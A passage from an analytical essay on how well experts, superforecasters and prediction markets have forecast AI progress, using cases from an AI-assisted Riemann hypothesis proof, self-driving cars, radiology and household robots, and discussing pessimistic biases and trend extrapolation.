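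On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had said that no human or machine had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

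In December 2024, the researchers' median forecast was a wait of about 29 years, but AI took 21 months, so the forecast was about 17 times too long. Simon's forecast of machines that could do any human work was at least 3.3 times too short. Measured in years, Simon's error is still larger, at 46 years so far compared with about 28 for the mathematics forecast. Some respondents may also have thought an early solution quite possible, since 2054 was only the median date.

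Other forecasters came closer, but hardly anyone expected a solution in 2026:

| Forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | When could AI solve a problem of this kind? | About 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040? | 60% |
| Todd | Will AI solve one by December 2027? | 7% |
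| Metaculus, June 2026 | When will AI, working independently, solve one and have the proof published in a journal? | December 2035 |

The experts' median of 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter gave 81% and the least confident quarter gave 30%. Only 17 people had contributed to the forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Its terms are also stricter, because a solution by AI does not count until a journal publishes the proof.

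Panel members who gave low figures often argued from the past. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, which is a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the probability that anybody would solve another between 2025 and 2040 was

$$1 - 0.96^{15} \approx 0.46,$$

and AI might not be involved. This is the "external" approach that Kahneman and Tversky recommended as a cure for optimism. It worked badly here because the 25 years were a record of human mathematicians, and the forecast concerned something that had never tried before.

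Todd made a different mistake. He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". Many people who think carefully about intelligence draw that distinction, but it made his forecast worse. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

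### Cars, scans and laundry

Overoptimism continued after 2016. Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with driverless cars, which newspapers and companies had promised for 2020. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised that a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves within about a year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small part of Austin, with an employee in the front seat.

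Another company, Waymo, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the forecasts were too early rather than absurd. People still do nearly all the world's driving. Engineers usually blame rare events. If, once every 1,000 miles, a car meets something its training did not cover, a 50-mile test drive will nearly always go well, but an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year will have about ten such encounters. Bar-Hillel's point about machine translation applies here too, since the easy miles come first and the remaining ones are different. According to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the 2023 survey, truck driving was the only job or task whose expected date had moved noticeably later since the year before.

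Musk also had money at stake, because Tesla had been selling an option called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. His record weakens one argument for Simon's sincerity, which is that people who exaggerate for money avoid naming dates that will soon embarrass them. Musk kept naming such dates for a decade, and investors kept backing him.

Geoffrey Hinton was too optimistic about radiology. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Software has become good at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with the patient's history, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the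 analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He might have learned what else radiologists do by spending a few days in a hospital, but he would not have learned it from a better theory of intelligence.

Household robots have taken longer than researchers predicted. In a 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2022. In 2022, respondents moved the date to 2027. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but in early 2026 Narayanan still described a robot that does the laundry in an ordinary home as a future development. Researchers commonly attribute the delay to a shortage of data, since the web contains trillions of words but few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a shirt.

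The researchers surveyed in 2016 were 90% sure that a machine would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, but Alexander found that none had by June 2023. Perhaps no leading laboratory tried very hard. The survey had asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, so the forecast may have been right even though nobody built such a machine.

### Ignorance and the direction of error

The simplest explanation for this mixture is that people who don't understand intelligence make mistakes in both directions. The 2016 survey fits this explanation well, with as many dates too early as too late, and so do the Metaculus results taken together. The respondents also had no firm opinions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of them for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half for its probability by certain years. The first group's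 answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years.

However, random error cannot explain why nearly all the surprises about language models and mathematics were in the same direction. Forecasters must have shared a bias, as Simon's generation did, but this time toward pessimism.

Researchers seem to have judged how hard a task would be for AI by roughly how hard people find it. In the 2023 survey, they expected folding laundry to be feasible within ten years, wiring a new house in 17, proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 22 and solving a famous open problem in 27. AI solved a famous open problem when folding laundry was still not feasible. Grace and colleagues also asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, and the AI researchers often named jobs like their own. The most common category of answer was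 computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77.

This is good evidence for part of Mitchell's argument. Sixty years after Dartmouth, experts still had no scientific account of intelligence, and they seem to have judged how hard tasks would be for machines by how hard they are for people. But it counts against the premise that substitutes for a scientific account mostly make the goal look nearer. This one made the goal look further away, because it put mathematics among the large tasks remaining.

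Respondents may have had other reasons for their order. In 2023, robots were visibly improving and language models were still bad at arithmetic, so somebody who judged only by recent results might have ranked laundry ahead of mathematics without considering how hard either task is for people.

### Whether researchers overcorrected

Researchers who remember past failures may become too pessimistic. Some evidence fits this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered Grace's questions in 2016. The combined date for human-level AI given by the people who answered both moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI was advancing quickly at the time. But the 2019 respondents as a whole gave about the same date as the whole 2016 group, and they expected AI to do many individual tasks sooner.

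If bad memories of an AI winter caused the pessimism, researchers with long careers should be the most cautious. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that time in the field made no significant difference to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so few can have been researchers during the winter of the late 1980s. They may have learned its lessons from teachers and textbooks, but the survey can't show whether they did.

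Superforecasters and members of the public underestimated AI most, but they had no failed predictions about AI to overcorrect for. Superforecasters have learned from other subjects that dramatic change is rare and that forecasts should start from how often similar things have happened before, which is usually good advice. Overcorrection could have made some AI researchers more cautious, but a general expectation that the future will resemble the past explains more of the pattern.

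### Trends without a theory

Some of the best recent forecasts came from people who extended a line on a graph. In 2022 Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for a general AI system by many years, at about the time Google published its paper on PaLM, a language model that resembled GPT-3 but used more computing power. The paper showed that a known trend had continued, and it contained no new principle. One forecaster wrote that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore". Alexander was unimpressed by how much the site's date had swung back and forth, but that last change was in the right direction.

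A forecast depends on whether the forecaster extends a trend linearly or exponentially. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 12% after another two years, while one who expects it to keep doubling expects 64%. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not fully appreciate this difference and wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. By the end of the year he had corrected both mistakes without needing a theory of intelligence, and his forecasts improved.

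Expert forecasts can differ by years from the trend METR measures. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. METR estimates that, over the long run, the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, going from 3.1 hours to 8 would take about 1.4 doublings, or ten months, so AI would reach eight-hour tasks in early 2027.

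Extrapolating from trends can also make predictions too pessimistic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported in 2021 that accuracy on its benchmark rose very slowly as models grew, and said that if this continued, progress would require better algorithms. Scores rose sevenfold within about eighteen months. People can find several trends in the same data, and a trend in test scores doesn't show what score would count as human-level AI. In a separate forecasting exercise, held before o3 appeared, the median forecaster expected a lower FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than AI had reached by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

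Even so, the success of trend-followers counts against the strongest version of the limited-understanding explanation, which holds that nobody could get the dates about right without a theory of intelligence. Several people have done so over a year or two, for things that are measured regularly. Simon had no such measurements. He might have forecast better with a theory, but twenty years of test scores might also have been enough.

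### Test scores and real work

Pessimists reply that benchmarks exaggerate what machines can do, for example by leaving out the messy parts of a job. Prieto's results fit this view, since benchmark scores beat the forecasts while most of his other measures fell short of them. Radiology and driving fit it too, because good performance on a test was a poor guide to performance on the whole job. The economy also still looks much as forecasters expected.

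The reply works less well for revenue and mathematics. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year months before superforecasters expected it to reach $90 billion. In mathematics, a model cannot have memorised the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some mathematicians nevertheless think that a proof is worth less than it seems if nobody learns from it. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that they were learning little from the Navier–Stokes solution, and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper to explain it. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker result that human experts have been able to understand, and one mathematician called its implications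 "staggering". The pessimistic predictions were still wrong, because the survey had asked when AI could solve such a problem, not when people would understand the solution.

High benchmark scores therefore don't prove some pessimists wrong, mainly those who doubted that AI would soon take over whole occupations. But the forecasts about mathematics and about benchmark scores themselves were still too pessimistic. If a superforecaster predicts that a machine will score 13% on a test and it scores 50%, the forecast is wrong whatever the test measures.

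### Forecasts that are still open

Most of the dates forecast for human-level AI have not arrived yet. In 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The date for a 50% chance had been 2060 in the 2022 forecast, almost unchanged from 2016. Nobody yet knows whether 2047 is too early or too late, and the errors about mathematics don't settle it, because the definition of high-level machine intelligence includes every physical task.

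Expected dates have since moved much closer. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Its members gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects similar revisions by other forecasters, along with the views of many sceptics. The AI Futures Project has a fairly good record so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, and that Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was well above the scenario's figure for the leading company.

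People who work at AI companies also expect more of AI than outsiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, thought AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. The staff know more about unreleased models, and they have more to gain if they are right. Simon and Minsky also knew more about their programs than anybody else, but the dates they predicted were still wrong.
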